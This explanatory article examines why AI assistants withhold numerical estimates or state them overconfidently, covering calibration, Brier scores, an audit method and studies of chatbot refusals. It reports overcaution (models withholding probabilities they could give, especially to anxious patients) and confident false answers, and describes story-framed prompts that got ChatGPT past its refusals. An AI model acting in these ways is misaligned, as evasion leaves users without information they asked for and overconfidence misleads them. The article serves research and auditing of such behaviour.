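# When AI assistants avoid giving numbers, and when they should commit to an estimate

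## What it means to avoid a number, and how a number is judged

Number avoidance is an AI assistant's habit of answering a question about a chance, a quantity or a date without a usable figure when it could have given one. AI assistants here are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models, programs that have learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. People now ask them questions they once took to a doctor, a solicitor or a well-informed friend, and many of those questions need a number in the answer. Researchers have also documented the opposite fault, stating a figure or a fact with more confidence than the model's knowledge supports, and correcting either fault can make the other worse.

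### Seven answers to one question

Suppose someone in England has just accepted an offer on their flat and asks an assistant for the chance that the sale falls through. Five replies are easy to imagine:

- A point estimate, which is a single number: "About 25%."
- An interval, which is a range stated with the probability that it contains the true value: "I'm 80% sure that between 20% and 35% of sales like yours fail."
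- A vague word: "It's possible, but most sales go ahead."
- A disclaimer with no number: "A lot depends on the survey and the buyer's mortgage. Your estate agent can tell you more."
- A refusal: "I can't predict the outcome of an individual sale."

The seller asked for a chance, and there is public information on that, although the refusal is true in the sense that nobody can know what this buyer will do. The UK government's *Home buying and selling reform roadmap* (2026) puts the share of transactions that fall through at around one in three. The property data company TwentyCi has a lower figure, 23.7% for the first quarter of 2026. Mortgage Solutions' *Fall through rates decline but London completions wobble* (2026) explains this as the percentage of listings with an agreed sale that failed to complete. Each figure is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in a relevant group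 of past cases. The difference between them is a decent reason to answer with an interval, but not to withhold an estimate.

The vague word "possible" is a hedge, wording that weakens a claim without stating how uncertain the speaker is. The seller has to guess what probability it stands for, and the model may not use such words consistently either. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests this consistency by giving a model a probability, asking for the word or short phrase that best describes it, and then asking what number from 0 to 100 that phrase represents. If the model uses these phrases consistently, the final number should be close to the original probability. Even if the model passes, the seller may interpret the phrase differently.

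Refusals and bare disclaimers are both abstentions, since neither answers the question. An answer with many caveats is harder to classify. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models hold back on questions they cannot answer. It uses a language model to mark the responses, with instructions to count "I don't know", "I can't say" and other expressions of high uncertainty as abstention. Under that rule, "about 25%, though I'm very unsure" could be marked as either an abstention or an answer, though it plainly answers the seller's question.

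Two other kinds of reply contain numbers but still avoid the question. One is a range too wide to use, such as "somewhere between 5% and 90%". It is almost certainly right, but it can't help anyone decide whether to book a removal van. The other is a probability near 50%, such as "It's a coin flip". Both base rates are well below a half, so this answer avoids the question unless there is specific bad news about this buyer. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models received an urn problem with a hedged report of which colour of chip someone had drawn, and had to return an updated probability. The researchers coded an answer of exactly 0.5 as declining, separately from outright refusal. In every configuration, at most 1.4% of answers fell just above that point, between 0.5 and 0.6, so there were few small updates that the coding could have mistaken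 for declining. Some things really are 50% likely, so one such answer proves little, but many of them on questions with base rates far from 50% are much stronger evidence of avoidance.

### How an assistant is made

Which of these replies the seller gets depends partly on how the developer trained the assistant. Developers start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. The resulting model may have learned a lot about house sales and still be no help to the seller, because it continues text instead of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produces George W. Bush, then continues with text about an executive order, a gambling law and the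 calendar for 2009.

To turn this into an assistant, the developer first trains the model on examples of instructions with good responses. Preference training follows. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare answers and pick the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. More recent training methods add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems.

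A grader here is whoever or whatever scores an answer, such as a rater, a reward model or an answer key. A mathematics problem can be checked against a key, but "about 25%" can't be checked until the sale completes or collapses, and even then a single outcome can't show whether 25% was a good estimate. A rater comparing two replies to the seller can judge only how sensible each one seems, and so may reward either the tidy number or the careful-sounding disclaimer.

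### Calibration, sharpness and the base rate

Judging probabilities like these requires looking at many forecasts together. Meteorologists worked out most of the method, because they issue probabilities every day and soon find out what happened. In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues define a forecaster as calibrated if events declared to have probability *p* occur with relative frequency *p*. For example, of all the sales a calibrated forecaster calls 15% likely to fail, about 15% should fail.

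Sharpness is how far probability forecasts move from the base rate towards 0% or 100%, or how narrow interval forecasts are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that sharpness can be measured from the forecasts alone, while measuring calibration also requires the outcomes. They advise making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

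The invented table below has ten agreed sales, three of which fell through. Ann always states the base rate. Ben looks at each sale and says either 15% or 65%. Cat sorts the sales exactly as Ben does but says 5% or 95%.

| Sale | Fell through? | Ann | Ben | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | No | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 3 | Yes | 30% | 65% | 95% |
| 4 | No | 30% | 15% | 5% |
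| 5 | Yes | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 6 | No | 30% | 65% | 95% |
| 7 | No | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 8 | Yes | 30% | 65% | 95% |
| 9 | No | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 10 | No | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Brier score | | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated because she said 30% for all ten sales and three failed. Ben is also calibrated, within rounding, because one of his seven 15% sales failed (14%) and so did two of his three 65% sales (67%). But Ann gave every seller the same number, so a seller who already knew the base rate would learn nothing from her, while Ben warned three sellers that their sales would probably fail. Cat is the sharpest but is overconfident, because 14% of her 5% sales failed and a third of her 95% sales went through.

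Ann's trick also works at scale. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, Gneiting and colleagues compared an ideal forecaster, who saw the current state of the atmosphere, with a "climatological" one, who issued the same long-run distribution every time. Both did essentially perfectly on the standard calibration check, although the climatological forecaster's distributions were about 1.4 times as wide. According to *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019), two such forecasters differ only in the information behind their forecasts.

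The flat sale shows how a little information can change an estimate. Property Industry Eye's *Fall through rates edge down across most regions year on year* reports, again from TwentyCi, that around 38% of collapses come within four weeks of the agreement. Of 100 agreed sales, about 24 will eventually fail, around nine of them in the first four weeks. If hardly any sales complete that quickly (the government's average from accepted offer to completion is around 120 days), 91 remain, of which about 15 will fail. An assistant should therefore tell a seller whose sale has lasted four weeks that the chance of collapse is about 16%, down from 24%. If the starting figure is the government's one in three, the same calculation gives about 24%. An assistant could give the updated estimate in a sentence if it asked how long ago the seller accepted the offer.

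A base rate is still a reasonable answer when the assistant has no other information, and it is better than "it depends". It is evasive only when the assistant has the details of the case and ignores them.

### The Brier score

The bottom row of the table puts calibration and sharpness into one number. The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For *n* forecasts, take the average:

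$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ the outcome, and a lower score is better. For sale 3, which fell through, Ben said 65% and scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225. Ann said 30% and scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. For sale 6, which completed, Ben's higher estimate gives him the worse score, 0.4225 against Ann's 0.09. Over all ten sales, Ben averages 0.15 and Ann 0.21. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, whatever happened.

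The Brier score comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worked through ten real forecasts of rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19, better than the 0.42 that a constant forecast of 30% would have scored. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so those figures are double the modern ones, 0.095 and 0.21.) He complained that earlier scoring schemes tempted forecasters to predict something other than what they expected. Under his score, forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe, which makes it a proper scoring rule.

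Brier also asked what happens if the forecaster gets the base rate wrong. Saying 20% every time instead of 30% would have worsened the score only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44 on his scale. The difference between the published rates of 24% and one in three matters about as little, since a constant 24% and a constant 33% both score 0.21 in the invented table. An assistant that withholds a number because the published rates disagree therefore spares the seller only a very small error.

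Cat's score of 0.18 may seem surprising, because she is overconfident and still beats Ann. She does so because she can tell risky sales from safe ones, which Ann does not try to do. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* notes that real forecasts can also be badly calibrated and yet closer to the truth on average than the long-run rate. Ten forecasts are enough to illustrate the calculation, but far too few to show who is good at forecasting. If sale 8 had gone through, Cat would have scored 0.27, worse than Ben's 0.18 and Ann's 0.17.

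### Three kinds of number

Everything so far concerns forecasts of events. The sale will either complete or fall through, and the probability can then be tested against the outcome. A question about a date, such as "When will I get the keys?", also has an answer that lies in the future, though the natural reply is a range of weeks.

Other questions ask for a quantity that already exists, such as the number of housing transactions in the UK each year (about 1.2 million, according to a government roadmap). A grader can measure how far off a single answer is without collecting a hundred similar cases. More often, the difficulty is that the question is ambiguous. The same roadmap says failed sales cost consumers about £400 million a year, and cites research from the bank Santander that puts the cost to the whole economy at £1.5 billion. An assistant that answers "what do failed sales cost?" with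 either figure needs to say whose cost it means.

The third kind is confidence in one's own answer. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, give the example of a model that writes a patient's case report and puts 60% confidence on Condition A being the correct diagnosis. The patient's condition is already fixed, so the 60% reflects the model's limited information about it. Graders can treat this number much like a forecast, with "the answer was correct" as the event. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked models trivia and science questions, had them give a guess and a probability that it was right, then checked the guesses. They also point out that a system that guesses at random on yes/no questions and reports 50% confidence each time gets a perfect calibration error, even though its confidence is useless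 for telling good answers from bad. Partly for this reason, they also report the Brier score.

It is easy to mix these kinds in one sentence. "There's a 25% chance it falls through, and I'm fairly confident of that" gives a forecast and then the speaker's confidence in that forecast. A seller who hears only "fairly confident" may think the sale is safe.

### Evasion and overconfidence

An assistant can fail by withholding a number it could have given, or by giving one with more certainty than its knowledge supports. Band and colleagues described both failures in 2024 models. When a model lacked knowledge of a topic, it usually made false claims with complete confidence, though a few strong models abstained instead. They consider abstention milder but still count it as a failure, because it doesn't tell the user which claims are plausible or how likely each one is.

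*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how language models communicate risk, reviews evidence that models avoid numbers and that they give unreliable ones. Jackson and colleagues (2025) found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when people may need the number most. Harsha and colleagues (2023) found that models reported near-maximum confidence in their explanations, 94% on average, regardless of the explanations' quality. The two studies tested different tasks, so they do not show that a single system has both faults.

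Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports a test of factual knowledge across 41 topics, with no web search allowed. Graders marked each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Claude Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its rate of false answers was also 6% higher. The model abstained on some questions, yet elsewhere in its testing Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which it "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure". The test cannot show how many of the abstentions were evasions, because "I don't know" is the right reply when the model has no idea. Finding that out would require checking whether the model had a usable answer to give.

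## Checking whether a model withholds numbers it could give

When a model avoids giving a number, an auditor can often find out whether it could have given a usable one by asking again in a form that requires a number and comparing the answer with what happened.

### The audit, step by step

1. Collect a hundred or more questions whose outcomes the auditor knows and the model doesn't. The events should come after the model's training data ends, and web search should be off. Work out a base rate for each question from earlier cases.
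2. Put every question to the model in three separate conversations. Ask it openly ("Will my sale fall through?"), then with a request for a number ("What's the percentage chance that my sale falls through?"), then with a required format ("End your reply with a line reading 'Forecast: X%'").
3. Classify each reply as a point estimate, an interval, a vague word, a disclaimer or a refusal. Flag any range too wide to use and any answer of exactly 50%.
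4. Calculate the Brier score of the numbers from the required format, and the score that the base rate would have earned on the same questions.

If the numbers a model gives when the format requires them are more accurate than the base rate, the model had useful information about those cases and withheld it when it answered the open questions without numbers.

To classify replies, an auditor can adapt the coding scheme for refusals of harmful requests in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Coders first decide whether a reply delivered what the user asked for in full, in part or not at all. They ignore any stated refusal, because models sometimes state one and then comply. For replies that deliver nothing, they also record the stated reason: none, a lack of ability, a policy or an ethical objection. Two people independently coded 100 replies and agreed on every one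 at both steps. Under this scheme, "I can't predict the future, but I'd say 25%" is an answer. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) recommends a separate category for replies that disclaim and then answer, so that the caveats are also recorded.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor asks a model 100 questions about events, 40 of which happened. The model gives a usable number for 30 of them when asked openly, for 85 when asked for a percentage, and for 98 under the required format. Those 98 numbers have an average Brier score of 0.18, which is better than the 0.24 from answering 40% every time. The model could therefore give informative estimates for these events, but it usually left them out when asked openly.

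The average of 0.18 could still mislead, because it includes the 30 questions that the model answered openly, which may have been easier. The auditor should compare the model with the base rate on the other 68 questions alone. If the 30 averaged 0.15, the other 68 averaged 0.19, and the auditor can still conclude that the model was withholding useful estimates. But if the 30 averaged 0.04, the other 68 averaged 0.24, which is no better than the base rate, so the model had no useful estimates to withhold on those questions.

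Two questions still have no number. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as judges, handles missing answers by calculating worst-case bounds. Here, the average Brier score over all 100 questions would be 0.20 if both missing forecasts were as wrong as possible, with a score of 1 each, and 0.18 if both were perfect, so the conclusion is the same either way. For the open questions, with 70 numbers missing, the same calculation gives a range from about 0.05 to 0.75, which is too wide to support any conclusion about the model's accuracy.

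The middle way of asking, in which the user requests a percentage, helps explain the gap. In the example, the model gave 55 more numbers when asked this way, so on those questions it may have read "Will my sale fall through?" as a request for general advice. It gave another 13 only when the format required a number, which looks more like reluctance.

### Inability and unwillingness

If a model's estimates are more accurate than the base rate, that is good evidence that it was withholding them, but a model whose estimates are no more accurate may still be withholding. If the seller's assistant says "about 25%" under the required format, it has only repeated the base rate. The seller may not have known that rate, so a stricter auditor would count this as a withheld answer too.

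A good forecast under the format also doesn't show that the model had a finished estimate when it answered the open question, because the extra line in the prompt may have caused it to work one out. This makes little difference to the user, since adding one sentence to the prompt was enough to get the number.

A model's own explanation is poor evidence of whether it is withholding a number. In the urn experiments of *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, models had to estimate how reliable another participant's report was, and the true figure was 0.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one session that it had "no independent information about their honesty" and answered 0.5, which treats the report as worthless. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had "no track record for this participant yet" but answered 0.9.

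Control questions are more informative. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked twelve frontier models questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether Bitcoin would be higher in 30 days, and questions they could answer from the same panel of market data, such as whether an indicator stood above 42.6. A model that declined everything would seem suitably cautious on the first kind but fail the second. The twelve models declined 0 of 864 answerable questions, which rules out blanket refusal. But reading a figure off a panel is much easier than estimating one, so the models may still be reluctant to forecast.

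### Refusals that a different prompt removed

Pham and Cunningham ran the best-known early test in mid-2023 and reported it in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (2024). ChatGPT's training data then ended in September 2021, so they could ask it about 2022 and check the answers. Two research assistants gave each prompt to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a hundred times per model. ChatGPT refused when asked directly for monthly inflation and unemployment figures, but supplied them when asked for a scene in which Jerome Powell, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, looked back on those months in a speech.

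The same method worked for the Academy Awards. GPT-4's stories named the winner in the major acting categories from 42% of the time (Best Actress) to 100% (Best Actor), though they missed Best Picture. Direct prompts often did worse than random guessing. The researchers also asked for things no one could have foreseen, including winning lottery numbers, and both kinds of prompt failed. Those failures make it less likely that the award answers had leaked into the model's training data.

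ChatGPT could produce the economic figures it had refused to give, but it is less clear whether they were useful. Powell's inflation figures were on average comparable to a survey of consumers' expectations, and closer to that survey than to actual inflation. The forecasts got worse when the prompt mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although the news should have helped a good forecaster. Pham and Cunningham's suspicion that OpenAI had deliberately discouraged predictions was a guess.

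Models from 2024 also turned down direct requests for percentages. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used a dataset of near-daily queries from the 2024 US presidential campaign. One prompt told each model to predict the percentages of "favorable", "unfavorable" and "omit" answers to an exit-poll question. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave no usable percentages for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Some results of this kind were excluded because the model refused, and others because the researchers' software couldn't turn the reply into percentages.

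Claude 3 Haiku is the most informative case because it refused to answer for Harris but answered for Trump. Its stated reason, avoiding "making partisan predictions", would apply equally to both. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave figures for Harris once it had internet access, so a lack of information explains their earlier absence at least as well as unwillingness to answer.

The nine configurations that did answer all overestimated Harris's favourability. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put it well above 80% when polls showed opinion was about evenly split. It's quite possible that the models that refused had no better estimates. Parikh and colleagues warn that the models left in their analysis may be the ones most likely to give confident numbers.

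### Patients, severity and anxious wording

The study closest to the full audit is from medicine. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, simulated patients asking what words such as "rare" and "common" mean when they describe a medical risk. Each of four chatbots received 800 prompts, which varied in how serious the condition was and how anxious the patient sounded. In the first experiment, the chatbots could answer in any form. In the second, a system message (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) required a single probability.

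| Model | No number, all prompts | No number, severe condition | No number, anxious patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% |

Across the four models, a severe condition multiplied the odds of getting no number by 3.25, and anxious wording multiplied them by 4.63. Replies to anxious patients were also 69% longer.

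With the changed system message, all four chatbots supplied numbers. This is strong evidence that they had been withholding figures they could give. But the figures could have badly misled a patient. European Commission guidance defines a "rare" side effect as one that affects 0.01% to 0.1% of people. The chatbots took "rare" to mean 4.2% on average, which is at least 40 times too high for someone reading a medicine leaflet. Their average was closer to ordinary usage, since people in earlier surveys took "rare" to mean about 10%. The chatbots' numbers also can't be scored against outcomes, because they are interpretations of words, not forecasts.

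Newer models do something similar when they give advice. Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, gave three chatbots 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysm and asked whether to treat or observe. When the prompt described the patient in the third person, all three recommended one or the other in every case. When the patient wrote in the first person and was anxious about treatment, Claude Opus 4.6 didn't commit to a recommendation in 13 of the 67 cases, and Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT-5.4 didn't in one each. The medical facts were identical, so ignorance can't explain why Claude stopped committing in those cases. A doctor might also speak more carefully to a frightened patient, but the patient would still need the recommendation.

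### Vague words for known quantities

Models can be vague even when they are given the number. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested nine models by giving them 100 sampled probabilities from an imaginary forecasting system, for events such as floods, cancer and sightings of the northern lights. The model had to choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how uncertain the forecast was, each from a list of seven. Scores range from 0 to 1, and are higher when a model uses stronger phrases for higher values and lower when it never uses some of the phrases.

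GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on uncertainty, and no other model passed 0.40 on uncertainty. All nine models used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", however spread out the samples were. Stating the relevant statistics in the prompt didn't help, so poor arithmetic was not the cause.

The low uncertainty scores probably exaggerate the fault. When the researchers measured uncertainty by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The formula they used to generate the samples also gave even the most scattered forecasts a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points. There was little reason to call any of them "completely uncertain", but a model that never did so scored lower.

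### Wrong answers without a hedge

On factual questions, however, models may hedge too little. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 questions to five models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail removed. Overall, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge, with a range from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

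The hedges that did appear were weak signals that an answer was wrong. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The wording scored 0.56 on a measure of how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When given the full question, the models answered 98.3% of the time.

Two design details lower the count of hedges. The system prompt told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which leaves little room to express doubt. The raters also put answers with words such as "likely" and "generally" in the same middle category as plain statements, and that category counted as unhedged. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers were emphatic, but most users would take a plain false statement as a confident one.

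These results don't contradict the medical ones, because the questions were of a different kind. An auditor would find overconfidence by testing only trivia and avoidance by testing only medical risk, so the question set should include the topics that the assistant's users ask about.

### How far the old refusals persist

Outright refusals are now rare when the prompt requires a number. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts, all built around the format "Forecast: X%", on 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. GPT-4o gave no forecast 4.32% of the time, Claude 3.5 Haiku 3.16%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.79% and Llama 3.1 405B 0.76%. The models' Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, somewhat better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Many forecasts were close to 50%, which may reflect some of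 the old reluctance to commit to a number. It may also reflect real uncertainty, since some of the questions asked whether a financial rate or a temperature would be higher a week later.

Election forecasts also seem to have become easier to get. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) reported that ten chatbots all named a winner for the House and the Senate two weeks before the US midterms. This was an informal test on a partisan blog, and Wheeler had told the chatbots to read the polls and betting markets first and not to hedge, so the test is weak evidence of how they would answer an open question.

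An answer of exactly 0.5 is harder to notice than a refusal, and 2026 models differ widely in how often they give it. In the urn experiments, Claude Opus 5 never gave it in 1,320 sessions, while GPT-5.6 Luna gave it in about 30% of sessions and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 in 73%. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 8% to 23% when the researchers let it reason for longer. A safety filter blocked 54% of Claude Fable 5.1's sessions before the model produced any answer, and an auditor should count such blocks separately from the model's own replies.

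Whether an assistant still withholds numbers depends on the model, the topic and how the user asks. None of these studies tested a model on the same forecasting questions in all three ways. Jackson and colleagues collected open and forced replies but had no outcomes to score them against. Schoenegger and colleagues had outcomes but didn't ask open questions. There is therefore better evidence that models avoid giving numbers than that the missing numbers would have been accurate.

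### What can spoil the audit

The required format can affect the quality of a forecast as well as the model's willingness to give one. Aggarwal trained a small model to recognise unpredictable questions, but it recognised them only when the response format left room for reasoning. Under rigid formats, it gave confident wrong answers to questions it otherwise answered correctly. The format suggested above therefore requires a final line rather than a bare number, so that the model can reason first.

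Larger models seem less sensitive to how they are prompted. *OpenEstimate* (2025) varied the system prompt and the method of eliciting estimates for GPT-4o and o4-mini, and found no consequential effect on performance. Most of the prompts that Schoenegger and colleagues tried also made little difference, but two, including one that encouraged Bayesian reasoning, worsened the Brier score by about 0.03. That is half the gap in the worked example, so an auditor should try more than one format before concluding that a model lacks the knowledge.

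Dropping refusals before the analysis can hide the pattern that the auditor is looking for. Kashif and colleagues studied bias in 720 replies from three models. All 154 confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1 8B, which refused prompts about North Koreans roughly twice as often as prompts about Americans. The usual filter for refusals would have removed all of them. In an audit of numbers, a model that withholds estimates for severe illnesses would look both willing and accurate if the auditor scored only the questions it answered. Auditors should therefore report the refusal rate for each topic next to the Brier score.

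Small faults in the software that sorts replies can have large effects too. Kashif and colleagues' first filter missed 20 refusals because "can't" contained a curly apostrophe, and this shrank the gap between the two nationalities in one dataset from a ratio of 1.76 to 1.15. Aggarwal found that the results of a strict and a lenient program for extracting the models' decisions could differ by up to 100 percentage points for one model in one condition. Reading a sample of the replies by hand takes little effort and helps catch such faults.

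The result depends just as much on what counts as an answer. Aggarwal counted any stated probability as a commitment to a forecast. By that definition, the share of unpredictable questions on which models committed rose from 6.5% to 54.0% as Aggarwal added more market data to the questions. When only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50% counted, the 54.0% fell to 7.5%. Most of the models had given estimates near 50% for events that were close to coin flips, which is sensible rather than severely overconfident.

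Finally, the prompt can cause the hedging. One of the 38 prompts in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues let models decline to forecast if they thought they couldn't, and it accounted for 38% of all the refusals. That works out at about 40% of the replies to that prompt, compared with less than 2% for the other prompts. Aggarwal found in pilot runs that the words "50 = coin flip" stopped models from committing themselves on unpredictable questions.

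Warnings have the same effect. In the urn experiments, the researchers told GPT-5.6 Luna that the participants' reports "are not always accurate". Answers of exactly 0.5 rose from 34% to 72% when the participant was described as Black, and from 13% to 37% when described as white. In the sessions with other answers, average trust fell only from 0.83 to 0.77, so an auditor who looked only at those sessions would have thought the warning did almost no harm. Many products put similar warnings in their system prompts, so auditors should ask the model the open questions twice, once with the product's real system prompt and once with none, to measure how much of the avoidance comes from the instructions.

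## What developers' written rules say about numbers

An AI assistant may leave out a number because its developer told it to. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave, so an auditor who finds an assistant avoiding percentages should check those rules before blaming the rewards it received in training. The two companies' rules agree fairly closely on what to do when a user asks for a number, but differ more on what to do when a number would help and the user hasn't asked for one.

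### OpenAI's default against percentages

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Its guideline "Express uncertainty" says that, by default, the assistant should express doubt in conversational language and avoid quantifying it with percentages or confidence intervals unless the user or developer explicitly asks. OpenAI suggests "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" when the assistant has no leading guess, and "I think", "I believe" or "It might be" when it has a guess that could well be wrong.

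Under a separate rule, the assistant should use round numbers and words such as "about" for uncertain quantities, and it can give a range where appropriate. OpenAI's example is a question about how many species of megafauna (very large animals) went extinct in the last ice age. "Over 100" and "100-150" are both acceptable, but "127" is a violation because it is too precise. OpenAI seems to allow more precision when the assistant has looked the figure up. In another example, the assistant searches the web and gives Paraguay's population as "approximately 6,972,807", though "approximately" normally goes with a rounded number.

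Either rule could apply to the seller's question about their flat, depending on how the assistant words its answer. "About a quarter of agreed sales fall through" is a suitably rounded fact, while "There's a 25% chance that yours will" is a forecast, and OpenAI lists predictions among the kinds of uncertainty that the guideline covers. The two sentences tell the seller almost the same thing, but if the seller had only asked "Will my sale fall through?", a strict grader could accept the first and mark down the second.

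The guideline also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

This ranking works for questions like "What is the capital of Australia?" but not for an estimate like "25%", which is neither right nor wrong, whatever happens to the sale. The ranking also doesn't show how much better each outcome is than the next. An assistant that is 60% sure of a guess has a 60% chance of doing better than silence and a 40% chance of doing worse, so whether the guess is worth making depends on how much better a right answer is than silence and how much worse a wrong one is.

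OpenAI's examples suggest that doubt alone doesn't justify abstaining, even though its ranking puts "no answer" third. In one, a user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation, and neither company has officially confirmed a reason. The approved reply gives the reasons that reports suggest, adds another possible one and notes the lack of confirmation. The reply that OpenAI marks as a violation says that it's "hard to say" and "all just speculation at this point". OpenAI also marks "This question is too hard for me" as a violation when it is the answer to a difficult maths problem. By the same standard, an assistant should tell the seller what it knows about failed sales, even though it can't know what this buyer will do.

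OpenAI's rule of thumb is to communicate uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. The assistant should be more explicit when it is less sure or when a mistake would do more harm. This is hard to reconcile with the default against giving percentages. A seller might well book a removal van if the sale had a 5% chance of falling through but wait if the chance were 40%, and "it might fall through" describes both cases.

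Developers and users can override the default because OpenAI gives guidelines the lowest authority of any instructions in the document. A company that builds a forecasting tool, for example, can require a percentage in every reply. Context can also override a guideline, so an assistant could reasonably use percentages with someone who has spent the whole conversation comparing bookmakers' odds. But the sentence about percentages requires an explicit request, so a cautious model might not use them until asked.

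### How the rule developed

OpenAI added the default against percentages after publishing the first draft of the document in May 2024. That draft already contained the ranking, the Acme example and the suggested phrases such as "I think", but it had no rule against percentages and none about round numbers.

Another rule in the draft could produce disclaimers. On medical, legal and financial topics, the assistant was supposed to inform the user without giving regulated advice, and to keep any disclaimer short. In the draft's example, a user asks whether to buy Acme stock. The rejected reply is mostly disclaimer, while the approved one starts by declining to give direct financial advice, then offers to look up analysts' reports and set out the case for and against buying.

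By February 2025, OpenAI had added the default against percentages, the round-number rule and the megafauna example. The wording was the same in the April and October versions.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates. The December 2025 version added principles for teenage users. The August 2026 version clarified how to handle false premises, removed outdated guidance for older models and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Neither entry mentions percentages, but both mention unlisted minor edits, and the new section covers a closely related subject. The guideline's wording may therefore have changed, so it is worth checking the current version before judging a current ChatGPT model.

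### Anthropic's honesty norms

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, serves a similar purpose for Claude, although some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic relies more on general norms of honesty than OpenAI, which has rules about wording.

One of these rules is calibration. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when it matters, and should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. An assistant that has a decent estimate but replies "there's no way to know" conveys too little confidence, which breaks the rule as much as bluffing does.

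Anthropic also bans what it calls epistemic cowardice, meaning deliberately vague or non-committal answers given to avoid controversy or placate someone. An honest "I have no idea" is therefore fine. A grader will have difficulty judging whether an answer is deliberately vague, because the reply doesn't reveal the reason. An audit can show that the model had a useful estimate and left it out, but not that it did so to placate someone.

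Anthropic also does not accept that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. A seller who is refused an estimate may give notice on a rented flat without knowing how often sales collapse. Refusing can still look like the cautious choice because nobody can later prove a refusal wrong.

### A number requested, useful or unwelcome

If the seller asks "What's the percentage chance that my sale falls through?", both documents favour an answer like "about 25%". OpenAI's default against percentages doesn't apply when the user asks for one, and under Anthropic's norms Claude should give a figure that matches its actual confidence. "It's possible, but most sales go ahead" would be a poor answer under either document.

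Suppose instead that the seller asks only whether to book the removal van. A number would help, but OpenAI's default favours an answer like "there's a fair chance of delay". The assistant can still mention that about a quarter of sales collapse, since that is a fact about sales. Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer information the user would want unless something outweighs it, which favours including the figure. But a careful verbal answer could also satisfy the calibration norm, so Claude has considerable discretion and its answer is harder to grade.

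This affects how an auditor should interpret the gap between answers to open questions and answers to requests for a percentage. If the model in the earlier worked example came from OpenAI, the default could explain the 55 extra numbers it gave when the user asked for a percentage. The default wouldn't explain the 13 that the model gave only when a format was required, because the user had already asked for a percentage.

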